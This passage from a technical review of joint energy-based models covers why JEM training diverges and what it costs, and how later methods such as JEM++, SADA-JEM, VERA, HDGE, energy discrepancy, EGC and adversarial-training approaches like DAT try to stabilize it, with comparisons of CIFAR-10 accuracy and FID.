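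The resulting energy function does not give an approximate density of the data. When Nijkamp and colleagues ran the samplers of earlier models for much longer than in training, the realistic images turned into oversaturated ones with far lower energy. A valid sampler would spend most of its time on such images, which means the models assign them most of their probability. One of these models was by Du and Mordatch, whose training method Grathwohl and colleagues adapted.

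In a companion paper, *Learning Non-Convergent Non-Persistent Short-Run MCMC Toward Energy-Based Model*, Nijkamp, Zhu and colleagues (2019) work out what such training does achieve. The weights stop changing when the average of ∇E is the same over real images and the sampler's output. In the simplest case, where training adjusts only the last layer, the generated images then match the real ones in their average features. The short-run sampler is therefore a usable image generator, even though it is, in their words, "a wrong sampler of a wrong model". They keep the sampler and discard the energy function. A JEM cannot discard it, because detecting unfamiliar inputs by their density requires the energy function.

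Grathwohl and colleagues describe a related symptom in their buffer. In CIFAR-10 models, chains that had run for a short time almost always showed frogs, and chains that had run for a long time almost always showed cars. If the chains had converged, an image's class would not depend on how long its chain had run. In a separate analysis of generated images, the 100 with the highest density were all cars. These results fit a sampler that mostly moves toward higher density, because the longer such a chain runs, the closer it gets to the highest-density images.

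The loss does not prevent the class of a generated image from depending on the image's age in the buffer, because it compares only averages. For example, the gradients of the cross-entropy and density terms with respect to the last layer's bias for class k cancel when the average probability of class k over the generated images equals the share of class k in the training data. A buffer can meet this condition even if each image's class depends entirely on its age. Short-run chains rule out this particular defect because they all have the same length.

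### How training breaks down

Grathwohl and colleagues report that the models behind their results "regularly diverged throughout training". They explain that training works as long as real and generated images have energies in the same range, so that the network has to learn to tell them apart. Once the energies drift apart, nothing in the contrastive loss brings them back, because the loss has no lower limit and the network can keep reducing it by raising the energy of the generated images. Sustek, Sadhu and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilized training of joint energy-based models and their practical applications*, contrast this with cross-entropy, whose softmax keeps probabilities between 0 and 1. They suspect that divergence begins when the sampler fails to deliver images with energies comparable to the data, which leaves lowering the energy of real images and raising that of generated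 ones badly out of balance. They also observed that the best sampler settings change during training, so settings that work at first can later yield no reasonable samples.

Grathwohl and colleagues traced divergence with the replay buffer to an occasional stored image whose energy is even higher than that of fresh noise. Its gradient is orders of magnitude larger than those of the other images, and a single update can wreck the model. The exact gradient would give such an image almost no weight, because it weights images by their density. An image whose energy is 38 above the typical level would have a relative density of e^−38, about 3 × 10^−17. A batch from the buffer, however, weights all its images equally.

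In all four of Knopov's runs, test accuracy was above 90% from about epoch 50 until training collapsed, between epochs 115 and 132. In the two runs with a complete record, the average energy of generated images jumped within one epoch from about −0.3 to about 38, while that of real images rose only to between 0.6 and 1. The largest gradient norm in an epoch, which had never exceeded 32 after the first epoch, reached 75,000 in one run and 84,000 in the other. Test accuracy fell to between 12% and 24%. This pattern suggests that the generated images were the source of the collapses, but Knopov did not store the records needed to identify the image that set off each one.

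Yang and Ji report that the official code, with 20 steps, regularly diverges before epoch 60, and that learning rates above 0.0001 make it diverge sooner. They found that when training diverged, generated images had pixel values far outside the normal range. These values cannot fully explain the divergence, because Knopov limited all pixels to between −1 and 1 and training still collapsed.

Grathwohl and colleagues tried several remedies.

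| Remedy | Result |
|---|---|
| Clipping gradients or energies, or ignoring images with unusual energy | Did not stabilize training without hurting classification or image quality |
| Lowering the learning rate | Helped consistently, but slowed learning |
| Taking more Langevin steps per update | Helped consistently, but slowed learning |
| Restarting from a saved checkpoint with a new random seed | Helped somewhat, less so late in training |

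When training diverged, Grathwohl et al. mostly restarted from checkpoints, and late in training they doubled the number of sampling steps from 20 to 40, which they say stabilized it. Knopov used 40 steps from the first epoch, and all four runs still collapsed before epoch 150. By then the learning rate had fallen to less than a tenth of its initial value. More steps and lower learning rates seem to delay divergence more than prevent it. The published settings are also not enough to reproduce the original results, which depended on someone watching the run and intervening.

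### What the procedure costs

Each Langevin step takes about as much computation as one update of a standard classifier, because it runs the network forward and backward once. A JEM update uses twenty of these steps, plus one pass each for the real and the generated images, so it takes roughly 22 times as much computation as a standard update. Grathwohl and colleagues report about 36 hours per model on a single GPU. Yang and Ji measured 30.1 minutes per epoch for the original JEM on their own hardware, or 75 hours for 150 epochs, not counting restarts. Knopov's 40-step runs took 27 to 31 hours each on an A100 data-center GPU before they collapsed.

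The abstract of the JEM paper claims that the approach "adds little overhead compared to standard classification training". This is true of the finished classifier, which has the same size and speed as a standard one, but it is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. The limitations section describes frequent divergence and restarts, and the discussion of related work calls this way of training energy-based models orders of magnitude slower than training a classifier.

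The original procedure also omits batch normalization, because it makes an image's energy depend on the rest of its batch. On CIFAR-10, removing it raised the standard classifier's error from 4.2% to 6.4%, about three times the increase caused by adding the density term. On SVHN, the error rose from 2.3% to 3.4%. Grathwohl and colleagues say in a footnote that they have since trained such models with batch normalization "without issue", but Yang and Ji note that neither the paper nor the code gives details. When Yang and Ji used batch normalization in a JEM whose chains start from random noise, the model neither classified accurately nor generated realistic images. They attribute this to the large statistical difference between noise and photographs, which distorts the batch averages.

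### Why failure is hard to detect

A sudden collapse is easy to notice, but it is much harder to tell whether a run that has not collapsed is learning a density. The usual check is the probability the model assigns to a test set, but computing it requires the normalizing constant Z, which is unknown. The average energy of test images cannot replace this check, because Z changes with every update. A falling average may mean that the model fits the data better, or only that it assigns lower energy to every input.

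The contrastive loss does not reliably show how well the model fits the data. It is near zero when the model matches the data, but also when the energy is the same for all images, or when training has shaped the network's gradients so that unfinished sampling chains stop at the energy of the real images. In Knopov's runs, the loss was about 0.01 in the last stable epochs and fell to about −37 during the collapse, so a lower loss did not mean a better model.

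The remaining check is to look at generated images, but these can also mislead. Images in the buffer have been through hundreds of steps under many successive versions of the network. At one of Knopov's checkpoints, they had an FID of 44.5, while images generated from noise by the final weights alone, with 1,000 steps, had an FID of 52.9. Grathwohl and colleagues computed their single-model image scores on the training buffer, reasoning that its chains had also started from noise.

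Nijkamp and colleagues test the energy function by running the sampler far longer than in training, which reveals when the function looks right only along the path of short chains. The test takes additional computation and requires data whose flaws a person can see. People can easily spot an oversaturated photograph, but not an implausible row in a table of measurements.

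## Making training more stable: better samplers and methods without them

Most attempts to stabilize JEM training date from 2020 to 2023. They range from small fixes to the Langevin chain to losses that need no generated images, and several train without diverging. It is less clear what density, if any, the stable versions learn.

### JEM++: shorter steps and better starting images

Yang and Ji kept the original JEM's loss, replay buffer and Langevin chain. They changed how far an image can move in one step, how often the chain runs the whole network, and where new chains start.

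To prevent the extreme pixel values described earlier, JEM++ clips every component of the pixel gradient to between −ε and ε before moving the image:

x̂ ← x̂ − (α/2) · clip(∇ₓE(x̂), ε) + noise.

With the settings ε = 1 and α = 0.2, clipping keeps the gradient from moving any pixel value by more than 0.1 per step, on a scale from −1 to 1. A very steep region of the energy surface can therefore no longer move an image far in one step. However, the clipping applies only to the pixel updates. If an image with very high energy still forms, it affects the weights as strongly as before.

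To save computation, JEM++ reuses gradients, a trick from a method for faster adversarial training. An image affects the energy only through the output h of the network's first layer, so the chain rule splits the gradient into two factors:

∇ₓE = (∂E/∂h) · (∂h/∂x).

Computing ∂E/∂h takes a full forward and backward pass through the network, while computing ∂h/∂x involves a single layer. JEM++ computes ∂E/∂h once, keeps it fixed for five small moves and then computes it again. Ten full passes produce 50 moves, but most of them use a slightly outdated gradient.

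An epoch of JEM++ took 12.5 minutes with 5 full passes per update, 20.1 minutes with 10 and 32.5 minutes with 20. The original JEM took 30.1 minutes with 20 steps. JEM++ is slightly slower at the same number of passes and saves time only because it can be trained with fewer.

Yang and Ji start new chains from a Gaussian mixture instead of uniform noise. For each class, they compute the mean and covariance of the training images' pixel values and draw starting images from the resulting Gaussians. These images already have the typical colors and smoothness of photographs, so they don't distort the batch averages as uniform noise did. This makes batch normalization usable again, which in turn allows ordinary stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1, whereas the original JEM was limited to Adam at 0.0001.

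Yang and Ji removed the components one by one on CIFAR-10, with 10 full passes per update.

| Version | Accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Complete JEM++ | 93.5% | 37.1 |
| Without clipping | 92.9% | 36.0 |
| Adam as the optimizer | 92.5% | 42.7 |
| Gaussian-mixture starts, no batch normalization | 91.1% | 39.8 |
| Noise starts, no batch normalization (diverged at epoch 28) | 88.6% | 35.1 |
| Noise starts with batch normalization | Failed | Failed |

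Each component raised accuracy, but the two lowest FIDs came from versions missing a component, so the changes produced a better classifier without improving image generation. Yang and Ji also found that accuracy and image quality improved together only until about epoch 100, after which accuracy kept rising while image quality declined.

JEM++ did not diverge with 20 passes and was fairly stable with 10. Yang and Ji describe training with 5 passes, which takes the least compute, as "highly stable" in their appendix, but Yang, Su and Ji (2022), in *Towards Bridging the Performance Gaps of Joint Energy-based Models*, mark it as regularly diverging.

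### SADA-JEM: flatter energies and unaltered images

Yang and colleagues looked at how much a slight shift in the weights changes the total energy of training images. The energy changed far more in the original JEM than in their other models. They regard this sharpness as a cause of poor generalization. It may also help explain why training diverges, since a single weight update can then change the energies a great deal.

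Their method, SADA-JEM, builds on JEM++ and adds sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), an existing technique that looks for weights whose whole neighborhood has a low loss. Each update has three steps:

1. Compute the gradient g of the total loss at the current weights θ.
2. Move temporarily to θ + ρ · g/‖g‖, which is approximately the worst point within distance ρ.
3. Compute the gradient there, and apply it to the original weights θ.

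The other change concerns data augmentation, the random cropping, padding and flipping of training images. Augmentation helps a classifier because it leaves an image's class unchanged, but it does harm in the density term, where the network learns the density of cropped and padded images and then generates images with the same defects. SADA-JEM therefore draws two batches per update, an augmented one for cross-entropy and an unaugmented one for the density term.

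The ablation on CIFAR-10 used 10 sampling steps throughout.

| Version | Accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|
| JEM | 89.5% | 36.2 |
| JEM with SAM | 90.1% | 35.0 |
| JEM++ | 93.5% | 37.1 |
| JEM++ with SAM | 94.1% | 36.6 |
| JEM++, no augmentation in the density term | 93.6% | 12.9 |
| SADA-JEM (both changes) | 96.0% | 11.4 |

Almost all of the improvement in FID comes from leaving out augmentation, so the earlier models' poor scores were largely due to their training images and only partly to their samplers. SAM raised accuracy by 0.6 percentage points in the versions with augmentation and by 2.4 points in the version without it. Some of the 2.4 points may be due to a smoother learning-rate schedule, which only SADA-JEM was stable enough to use and which Yang and colleagues say considerably improved both accuracy and FID.

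SAM seems to help keep training stable. When Yang and colleagues replaced it with a penalty on large energies, the model stopped generating realistic images after epoch 110. The distance ρ also has to be chosen carefully. Accuracy was 96.0% at ρ = 0.2 but 91.9% at ρ = 0.8, and a variant of SAM diverged after two epochs at its largest setting.

SADA-JEM does not make the sampler more valid. Its published settings set the Langevin noise to zero, so each chain just follows the gradient toward lower energy. The images also got worse with more steps, as FID rose from 9.4 at 5 steps per update to 11.4 at 10 and 13.1 at 20. With a valid sampler, longer chains should give a better fit. As with the short-run samplers of Nijkamp and colleagues, a good FID does not show that the energy function describes the data.

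SAM doubles the computation needed to update the weights, but sampling is still the largest single component. By the count used earlier, the original JEM needs about 22 passes per update, while SADA-JEM with 5 sampling steps needs about 11: 5 for sampling, and 2 each for the augmented, unaltered and generated batches. Yang and colleagues describe the overall training speed as comparable to that of JEM and JEM++.

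### VERA: a generator in place of the chain

Grathwohl, Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *No MCMC for me*, replaced the chain with a second network that generates an image in one pass. (MCMC, or Markov chain Monte Carlo, is the family of methods that includes Langevin sampling.) Their method, VERA, rests on an exact formula for the normalizing constant:

log Z = max over q of [ H(q) − ⟨E(x)⟩ ],

where q is any distribution over images, ⟨E(x)⟩ is the average energy of images drawn from q, and H(q) is the entropy of q, which measures how spread out q is. For any q, the bracket equals log Z minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between q and the model, which is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

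Suppose there are only two images, A with energy 0 and B with energy −1.099. The exponentials of their negative energies are 1 and 3, so Z is 4, log Z is 1.386 and the model gives B a probability of 3/4.

| Generator | Minus average energy | Entropy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always produces B | 1.099 | 0 | 1.099 |
| Produces A and B equally often | 0.549 | 0.693 | 1.242 |
| Produces B three times out of four | 0.824 | 0.562 | 1.386 |

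Without the entropy term, the best generator would always produce B, the image with the lowest energy. The entropy term makes the best generator produce each image with the probability the model assigns to it.

VERA alternates between updating the classifier and updating the generator. The classifier's update lowers the energy of real images and raises that of generated ones, as in a JEM, with a small penalty on steep energies. The generator's update lowers the energy of the generated images while increasing their entropy. The entropy's gradient is hard to compute because it depends on the generator's density at each image, which is an integral over all the random codes that could have produced it. VERA estimates this gradient from 20 codes drawn close to the one actually used.

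The generator is never perfect, so VERA underestimates log Z and overestimates the likelihood. Training can therefore raise this estimate without raising the true likelihood. To test this, Grathwohl, Kelly and colleagues trained a model of handwritten digits whose likelihood they could compute exactly. Ordinary maximum likelihood reached an average log-likelihood of −791. VERA reached −1,138, or −1,214 without the entropy term, while persistent Langevin chains, the kind used in JEM, reached only −4,207. The chains produced convincing digits, but exact samples from the model trained with them did not look like digits, which shows that chain samples can look good even when the model's density is bad.

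That result does not apply to VERA's classifiers, which learned only after Grathwohl, Kelly and colleagues reduced the weight of the entropy term from 1 to 0.0001. With that weight, the ideal generator samples from the model's density raised to the power of 10,000. They point out that this is close to the power of 20,000 implied by the original JEM's sampler, so VERA has much the same temperature problem.

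VERA's classifiers never diverged and trained 2.8 times as fast as the original JEM. With equal weights on the cross-entropy and density terms, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 76.1%, with an FID of 27.5. Giving cross-entropy 100 times the weight of the density term raised accuracy to 93.2% but worsened FID to 30.5. Both FIDs come from images that had gone through 100 further sampling steps after training. In the equal-weight model, images straight from the generator had an FID of 32.4.

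VERA was also easier to apply to data other than images. With ten labeled examples per class and many unlabeled ones, it classified particle-collision records with 88.3% accuracy. Training on the labeled examples alone gave 81.2%, and a JEM with Langevin sampling gave 54.2%, barely better than guessing between the two classes. The JEM used the step size and noise that had worked for images, which may explain much of its low accuracy.

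### Contrastive training: comparing real images with each other

Liu and Abbeel (2020), in *Hybrid Discriminative-Generative Training via Contrastive Learning*, did without generated images. Their objective, HDGE, gives equal weight to log p(k | x) and log p(x | k), and approximates the latter by

log [ exp(fₖ(x)) / Σᵢ exp(fₖ(xᵢ)) ],

where the xᵢ are training images. HDGE thus replaces the normalizing constant with a sum over 65,536 recent training images, whose outputs the program keeps in a queue. Ordinary cross-entropy compares the logits of different classes for one image, while the new term compares the logit of one class across many images.

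This makes training cheap and stable, but it also changes what the network learns. If the comparison images follow the training distribution, the best possible logit is

fₖ(x) = log [ p(x | k) / p(x) ] + cₖ,

where cₖ is a constant for each class. By Bayes' rule, the ratio in brackets equals p(k | x) / p(k), which depends only on how strongly the image indicates the class. Suppose one cat photograph is a thousand times as likely as another, and both are unmistakably cats. Their ratios are the same.

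Cross-entropy then forces the logits to equal log p(k | x) plus a constant shared by all classes and images. The exponentials of log p(k | x) add up to 1, so at the optimum every image has the same LogSumExp and the same energy. In the ideal case, HDGE therefore learns no density of the inputs. The loss does not constrain the energy away from the training data, so the energy might still separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs, though it is not trained to. One version of the published pseudo-code also applies a softmax to the logits before computing the contrastive term, which removes any constant shared by an image's logits.

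Liu and Abbeel acknowledge part of this problem. They suspect that their approximation mostly teaches the network to tell categories apart, because images generated from HDGE improved when they added JEM's density term, with its Langevin sampling. HDGE still improved classification accuracy over cross-entropy alone, from 95.8% to 96.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 79.9% to 80.9% on CIFAR-100.

Sustek and colleagues' method, ST-JEM, does not diverge and also improved accuracy on images. They similarly attributed the improvement to the training procedure rather than to the generative part of the model. They also describe a variant, RES-JEM, that amounts to a JEM defined only on the training points. This restriction makes the normalizing constant a finite sum but leaves the energy of other inputs unspecified.

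### Energy discrepancy: comparing data with perturbed copies

Schröder, Ou and colleagues (2023), in *Energy Discrepancies*, proposed a loss that needs neither a sampler nor gradients with respect to the input, yet has the true density as its optimum. For each training input x, the program adds noise to get a perturbed point, and then adds fresh noise to that point M times to get M copies x′ⱼ. The loss for x, in the form that d'Hondt and colleagues use, is

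log [ w + (1/M) Σⱼ exp(E(x) − E(x′ⱼ)) ],

where w is a small positive number that stabilizes training. Take w = 1 and two copies. If the copies have the same energy as x, the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If their energies are 2 and 3 higher, it falls to 0.09, and if both are 2 lower, it rises to 2.13.

This loss avoids two weaknesses of the original contrastive loss. It cannot fall below log w, so raising the energy of the copies further and further reduces it very little. A copy's effect on the weight updates also falls exponentially with its energy, so a copy with extremely high energy has practically no influence, unlike such an image in JEM's replay buffer.

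Schröder and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and copies, the loss has a unique minimum where exp(−E) is proportional to the data density. As the noise increases, the loss approaches that of maximum likelihood. With little noise, it resembles score matching, which fits only the slopes of the log density. Score matching is "nearsighted" because, if the data form two separate clusters, the slopes within each cluster give almost no information about how many points belong to each.

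The proof requires a data density that is positive everywhere, but photographs fill only a tiny part of the space of possible images. Adding noise to a photograph almost always moves it out of that part, so the noisy copies are too easy to tell from real photographs. When Schröder and colleagues applied the loss directly to pixels, the energy was low at the data and rose so steeply elsewhere that the model was useless for generating images. They then defined the energy function on a compressed representation of the images instead. The resulting model did not classify images, and its FID on CIFAR-10 was 73.6, compared with 70.2 for the same design trained with Langevin sampling.

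The method is better suited to tables of measurements. In the experiments by d'Hondt and colleagues described earlier, the amount of computation it needed depended on the size of the table. On large tables, two copies per record were enough, and fitting, prediction and generation together took about 57 trillion operations, compared with 290 trillion for Langevin sampling. On small tables, the best setting used 64 copies and took 56 trillion operations, compared with 7.6 trillion for Langevin sampling.

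Neither version was a good generator. A decision-tree classifier could easily distinguish the rows they generated from real ones, especially on large tables. d'Hondt and colleagues also combined prediction and generation into a single score, from 0 for trivial models to 1 for ideal ones. On large tables, the JEM with energy discrepancy scored 0.48. Using a decision-tree classifier for prediction and a separate model for generation scored 0.65 with less than a fiftieth of the computation.

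### EGC: denoising instead of likelihood

*EGC* (2023) borrows its training method from diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Training adds noise of a known strength σ to an image and fits the gradient of the energy to that noise. In its basic form the loss is

‖ σ ∇ₓE(x + σz) − z ‖²,

where z is standard Gaussian noise. The best possible gradient points, on average, from clean images toward the noisy one, so moving against it removes noise. Repeating this at many noise levels teaches the network a path from pure noise to a realistic image.

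In *EGC*, one network classifies images in its forward pass and supplies the denoising gradient in its backward pass. Training needs one input gradient per image instead of twenty in sequence, although each weight update must differentiate through that gradient. *EGC* reports that this works better than fitting the density with Langevin sampling. It claims competitive image generation and strong classification, and shows generated images of about 1,024 pixels a side.

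Noise also solves the problem that makes energy discrepancy fail on pixels, because a noisy image distribution has a positive density everywhere. The remaining weakness is nearsightedness. If the network lowered the energy of all cat photographs by 5, the slopes around each photograph and the class probabilities would stay the same, so neither part of the training would do much to correct the change. This matters little for generating or classifying images, but it could distort results when comparing the densities of cats and ships.

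*A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models* (2026) addresses this weakness with a different loss, DiffCLF. The paper proves that DiffCLF recovers the true distribution at its optimum and, unlike score-based methods, can determine the relative weights of separate clusters. Its applications include sampling the states of physical systems and combining several generative models. If DiffCLF also works inside a classifier, it could make the energies of a denoising-based JEM comparable across classes.

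### Accuracy and image quality on CIFAR-10

The table compares the original JEM with JEM++, SADA-JEM, VERA and HDGE.

| Method | Sampling steps per update | Accuracy | FID | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original JEM | 20 | 92.9% | 38.4 | 30.1 min per epoch |
| JEM++ | 5 | 91.1% | 37.9 | 12.5 min per epoch |
| JEM++ | 10 | 93.5% | 37.1 | 20.1 min per epoch |
| JEM++ | 20 | 94.1% | 38.0 | 32.5 min per epoch |
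| SADA-JEM | 5 | 95.5% | 9.4 | Similar to JEM and JEM++ |
| SADA-JEM | 10 | 96.0% | 11.4 | Similar to JEM and JEM++ |
| SADA-JEM | 20 | 96.1% | 13.1 | Similar to JEM and JEM++ |
| VERA, cross-entropy weight 100 | None | 93.2% | 30.5 | 2.8 times as fast as JEM |
| VERA, cross-entropy weight 1 | None | 76.1% | 27.5 | 2.8 times as fast as JEM |
| HDGE | None | 96.7% | – | – |
| HDGE plus JEM's density term | As in JEM | 94.4% | 37.6 | – |

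Some of these figures differ between papers. JEM's accuracy is 92.9% with 20 sampling steps but 89.5% in the SADA-JEM ablation, which used 10. Liu and Abbeel list it at 94.4% in a comparison with larger batches and 200 epochs. The VERA paper lists HDGE with 96.7% accuracy and an FID of 37.6, but these results come from two different models, and the one that generates images uses Langevin sampling. FIDs are even less comparable. Yang and Ji note that the original JEM's FID comes from an ensemble of models, while theirs comes from a single model.

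The standard classifier used for comparison also varies. On CIFAR-10, SADA-JEM reached 96.1%, and Yang and colleagues report 96.2% for a network trained with cross-entropy alone. SAM also improves ordinary classifiers, though, and raised the standard network to 97.2%. On CIFAR-100, SADA-JEM reached between 75.0% and 77.3%, while the standard network with SAM reached 83.4%. So the density term still lowers accuracy by about one percentage point on CIFAR-10 and at least six on CIFAR-100.

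Image size is the other limit. Yang and colleagues report that images 224 pixels a side need more sampling steps to stay realistic than images 32 pixels a side, and they considered ImageNet to require too much computation for SADA-JEM. The JEMs later trained on ImageNet replaced the Langevin chain with an adversarial attack.

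## Using adversarial attacks in place of Langevin sampling, and the step to ImageNet

JEM training and adversarial training both use the gradient with respect to the pixels to make a new image, then update the weights to counteract the effect of those pixel changes. JEM's Langevin chain moves the image toward low energy, whereas a PGD attack moves it toward high classification loss while keeping it close to a labeled photograph. Researchers had already trained robust classifiers on full-size ImageNet photographs while JEMs still diverged on 32×32 images, so PGD was an attractive replacement for the Langevin chain.

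### What an attack does to the energy

The cross-entropy loss is the difference between two energies. With E(x, k) = −fₖ(x) as the energy of an image together with its label k,

−log p(k | x) = E(x, k) − E(x).

*Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mirza, Briglia and colleagues (2024) used this identity to analyze attacks. An attack that only has to make the prediction wrong raises E(x, k) and lowers E(x). Here is a made-up example with the classes cat, dog and ship, where the correct label is cat.

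| Image | Logits | Energy with the label cat | Energy of the image alone | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5, 0, 0 | −5.00 | −5.01 | 0.01 |
| Attacked | 4, 7, 0 | −4.00 | −7.05 | 3.05 |

As a density model, this classifier gives the attacked image almost eight times the density of the original.

Training on the attacked image counteracts the attack's effect on both energies by lowering E(x, k) and raising E(x). Training a JEM also raises the energy of images that a gradient search has just found, which serve as its contrastive samples. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) build a general framework on this link in *A Unified Contrastive Energy-Based Model for Understanding the Generative Ability of Adversarial Training*. They treat adversarial training as a biased form of maximum likelihood for the joint density of images and labels, with the attacked images as contrastive samples.

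### Why robust classifiers can generate images

Santurkar, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) found that one can generate, repair and edit images with an adversarially trained classifier by following the gradient that increases a class's logit. The same procedure produces noise with a standard classifier.

The energy view suggests why. In a standard classifier, many tiny changes to an image raise the logit for "bird" without making the image look more like a bird. Adversarial training searches for such changes around every training image and cancels their effect. The changes that still raise the logit are mostly too large for the attack to make, such as adding wings. *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2021) describes the result as a flatter energy function around real images, because training lowers the high energies E(x,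 k) of nearby adversarial examples. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025), which introduces a related method, EB-JDAT, likewise describes adversarial training as pulling adversarial examples back to low energy.

This theory explains why the gradients of the class logits look meaningful, but it does not imply that an image's energy reflects how common the image is.

Adversarial training alone produces a decent generator. Yin and colleagues list an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier, which has no density term, with an FID of 28.4, compared with 38.4 for the original JEM. The comparison favors the classifier because its images started from real photographs, while JEM's started from noise.

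The first methods to combine adversarial and energy-based training still used Langevin sampling. Zhu and colleagues' JEAT uses it with a replay buffer and adversarial examples based on the energy, and reached 85.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an FID of 38.2. Korst and Asadulaev (2022), in *Adversarial Training Improves Joint Energy-Based Generative Modelling*, added adversarial training to the classification term of JEM++. They found training more stable, but the FID was 41.2. By FID, neither method clearly generated better images than the original JEM.

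### A binary loss on the energy

Yin, Li and Rohde (2022), in *Learning Energy-Based Models With Adversarial Training*, replaced both the Langevin chain and the contrastive loss. Their network has a single output and uses no class labels. It learns to tell real images from images that PGD has moved toward low energy. The probability it gives to "real" is

D(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(E(x))),

and the loss for a real image x and a contrastive image x̂ is −log D(x) − log(1 − D(x̂)), or

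log(1 + exp(E(x))) + log(1 + exp(−E(x̂))).

This loss pushes energies in the same directions as the JEM loss, but neither of its terms can fall below zero. In the weight update, the energy gradient of a real image is multiplied by 1 − D(x), and that of a contrastive image by D(x̂).

| Energy | Factor for a real image | Factor for a contrastive image |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.007 | 0.993 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
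| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| 38 | 1.000 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ |

The last row uses the average energy that generated images reached when Knopov's JEMs collapsed. Such images affect the weight updates at full strength in the original loss, but have practically no effect here.

Yin, Li and Rohde tested whether the stability came from the loss or the attack by keeping PGD and going back to the ordinary contrastive loss. Even at a learning rate of one millionth, the difference between the energies grew quickly until it overflowed, so they credit the binary loss with most of the stability.

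PGD probably helps too. It rescales every gradient to length 1, so T steps of size η can move an image by at most ηT, however steep the energy function is. Langevin steps have no such limit unless the program clips the gradient, as in JEM++.

### How DAT trains a classifier

Dual Adversarial Training (DAT), by Yin, Zhang and colleagues, applies this binary loss to an ordinary classifier, with the energy again defined as minus the LogSumExp of the logits. It is called "dual" because it also replaces the plain cross-entropy term with adversarial training. One update on CIFAR-10 goes as follows.

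1. The program draws a batch of labeled images, applies strong augmentation and attacks each image with 10 PGD steps, within an L2 distance of 0.5. It computes the cross-entropy on the attacked images.
2. It draws a second batch of real images and applies only mild augmentation.
3. It draws images from an auxiliary collection and picks a random class k for each. It then moves each image up to T times by x̂ ← x̂ + η ∇fₖ(x̂) / ‖∇fₖ(x̂)‖, with η = 0.1 and no limit on the total distance.
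4. It computes the binary loss on the images from steps 2 and 3, adds it to the cross-entropy and updates the weights.

T starts small and grows during training to a maximum of 40 or 50. On ImageNet the maximum ranges from 15 to 110, depending on the network.

In step 3, the attack changes each image to increase the logit of a single class. Grathwohl and colleagues rejected this approach for the original JEM because it lowered accuracy, but Yin and colleagues chose it because increasing the LogSumExp of the logits often made DAT diverge. They suspect that picking a class first spreads the contrastive images more evenly over the kinds of image the model can produce.

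The auxiliary images matter because PGD adds no noise, so all the variety in the contrastive images must come from the starting images and the chosen classes. Yin, Li and Rohde showed in a two-dimensional example that when all starting points lay in one corner of the plane, false regions of low energy remained elsewhere because no attack reached them. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, DAT uses 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which both datasets came. For ImageNet, it uses 300,000 photographs from Open Images whose labels do not overlap with ImageNet's classes. A much smaller collection works nearly as well. With only 1,000 photographs, the FID of a ResNet-50 rose from 6.64 to 6.94.

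DAT can also start from random noise, but image quality is lower. On CIFAR-10, this gave an accuracy of 92.1% and an FID of 12.0, compared with 90.7% and 7.6 for the best image generator trained with auxiliary images. Starting from noise took up to 105 steps per update, each four times as long. At the usual batch size of 128, classification temporarily collapsed during training, so Yin and colleagues doubled the batch size. They report results for starting from noise only on CIFAR-10. One advantage of this method is that the images contain no traces of a starting photograph. Yin and colleagues mention such traces in their conference slides as a drawback of auxiliary images.

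### Limiting gradients and freezing batch normalization

Training with the binary loss can still fail. When Yin, Li and Rohde trained on photographs of faces, the network distinguished real from contrastive images with 100% accuracy after a few hundred updates, but the contrastive images had hardly changed from their starting points and showed no facial features. The network had probably found a few low-level cues that separated the two groups, and such cues give the attack no useful direction. Yin, Li and Rohde solved this with the R1 penalty, which penalizes the squared gradient of the output with respect to the pixels. Its weight needed tuning and ranged from 0.01 on CIFAR-10 to 100 on the cat and church datasets.

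DAT has no such penalty because, Yin and colleagues argue, adversarial training of the classifier already limits the gradients. Let J be the matrix whose rows are the gradients of the K logits with respect to the pixels. According to a theorem by Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2020), adversarial training with perturbations of limited L2 length is equivalent, under certain conditions, to ordinary training plus a penalty on the largest singular value of J. This value is the most that the logits can move per unit of small change in the pixels. No logit's gradient can be longer than this value, so the penalty limits all the gradients.

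The argument has a gap because the theorem assumes a loss that measures distances between logits, while DAT uses cross-entropy, which stays the same when the same amount is added to every logit. Adversarial cross-entropy can therefore limit how fast the differences between logits change across images, but it does not directly limit how fast their common level changes, and this level determines the energy.

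The experiment is more convincing than the theorem. Yin and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with the binary loss plus either adversarial or plain cross-entropy. The measured gradients stayed small throughout training with adversarial cross-entropy, but grew by orders of magnitude late in the run with plain cross-entropy.

Batch normalization remains a problem, as in the original JEM. With it, the binary loss oscillated and training failed to converge. DAT therefore has two stages. The first is ordinary adversarial training with batch normalization, and a pretrained robust classifier can replace it. The second adds the binary loss and freezes the normalization statistics at their first-stage values, so that an image's energy no longer depends on the rest of its batch. ConvNeXt, a newer network design, normalizes each image separately and needs no change.

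### What DAT learns in theory

A perfectly trained DAT model would not be a density model. The proof by Yin, Li and Rohde is short. Assume that the attack always finds the inputs where D is highest, and call that value α. Every contrastive image then contributes log(1 − α) to the quantity that training maximizes, and no real image can contribute more than log α. The average total is therefore at most

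log α + log(1 − α) ≤ −log 4,

with equality only at α = 1/2. To reach this maximum, D must be 1/2 on every input that the data distribution can produce (the support of the data) and at most 1/2 everywhere else. D = 1/2 means an energy of zero.

The optimum of the binary loss doesn't depend on how often an input occurs. In the earlier example with three images, A makes up two thirds of the data, B one third, and C never occurs. Maximum likelihood would give B an energy 0.69 above A's and push C's energy up without limit. The binary loss is minimized when A and B both have energy zero and C has any energy of zero or more.

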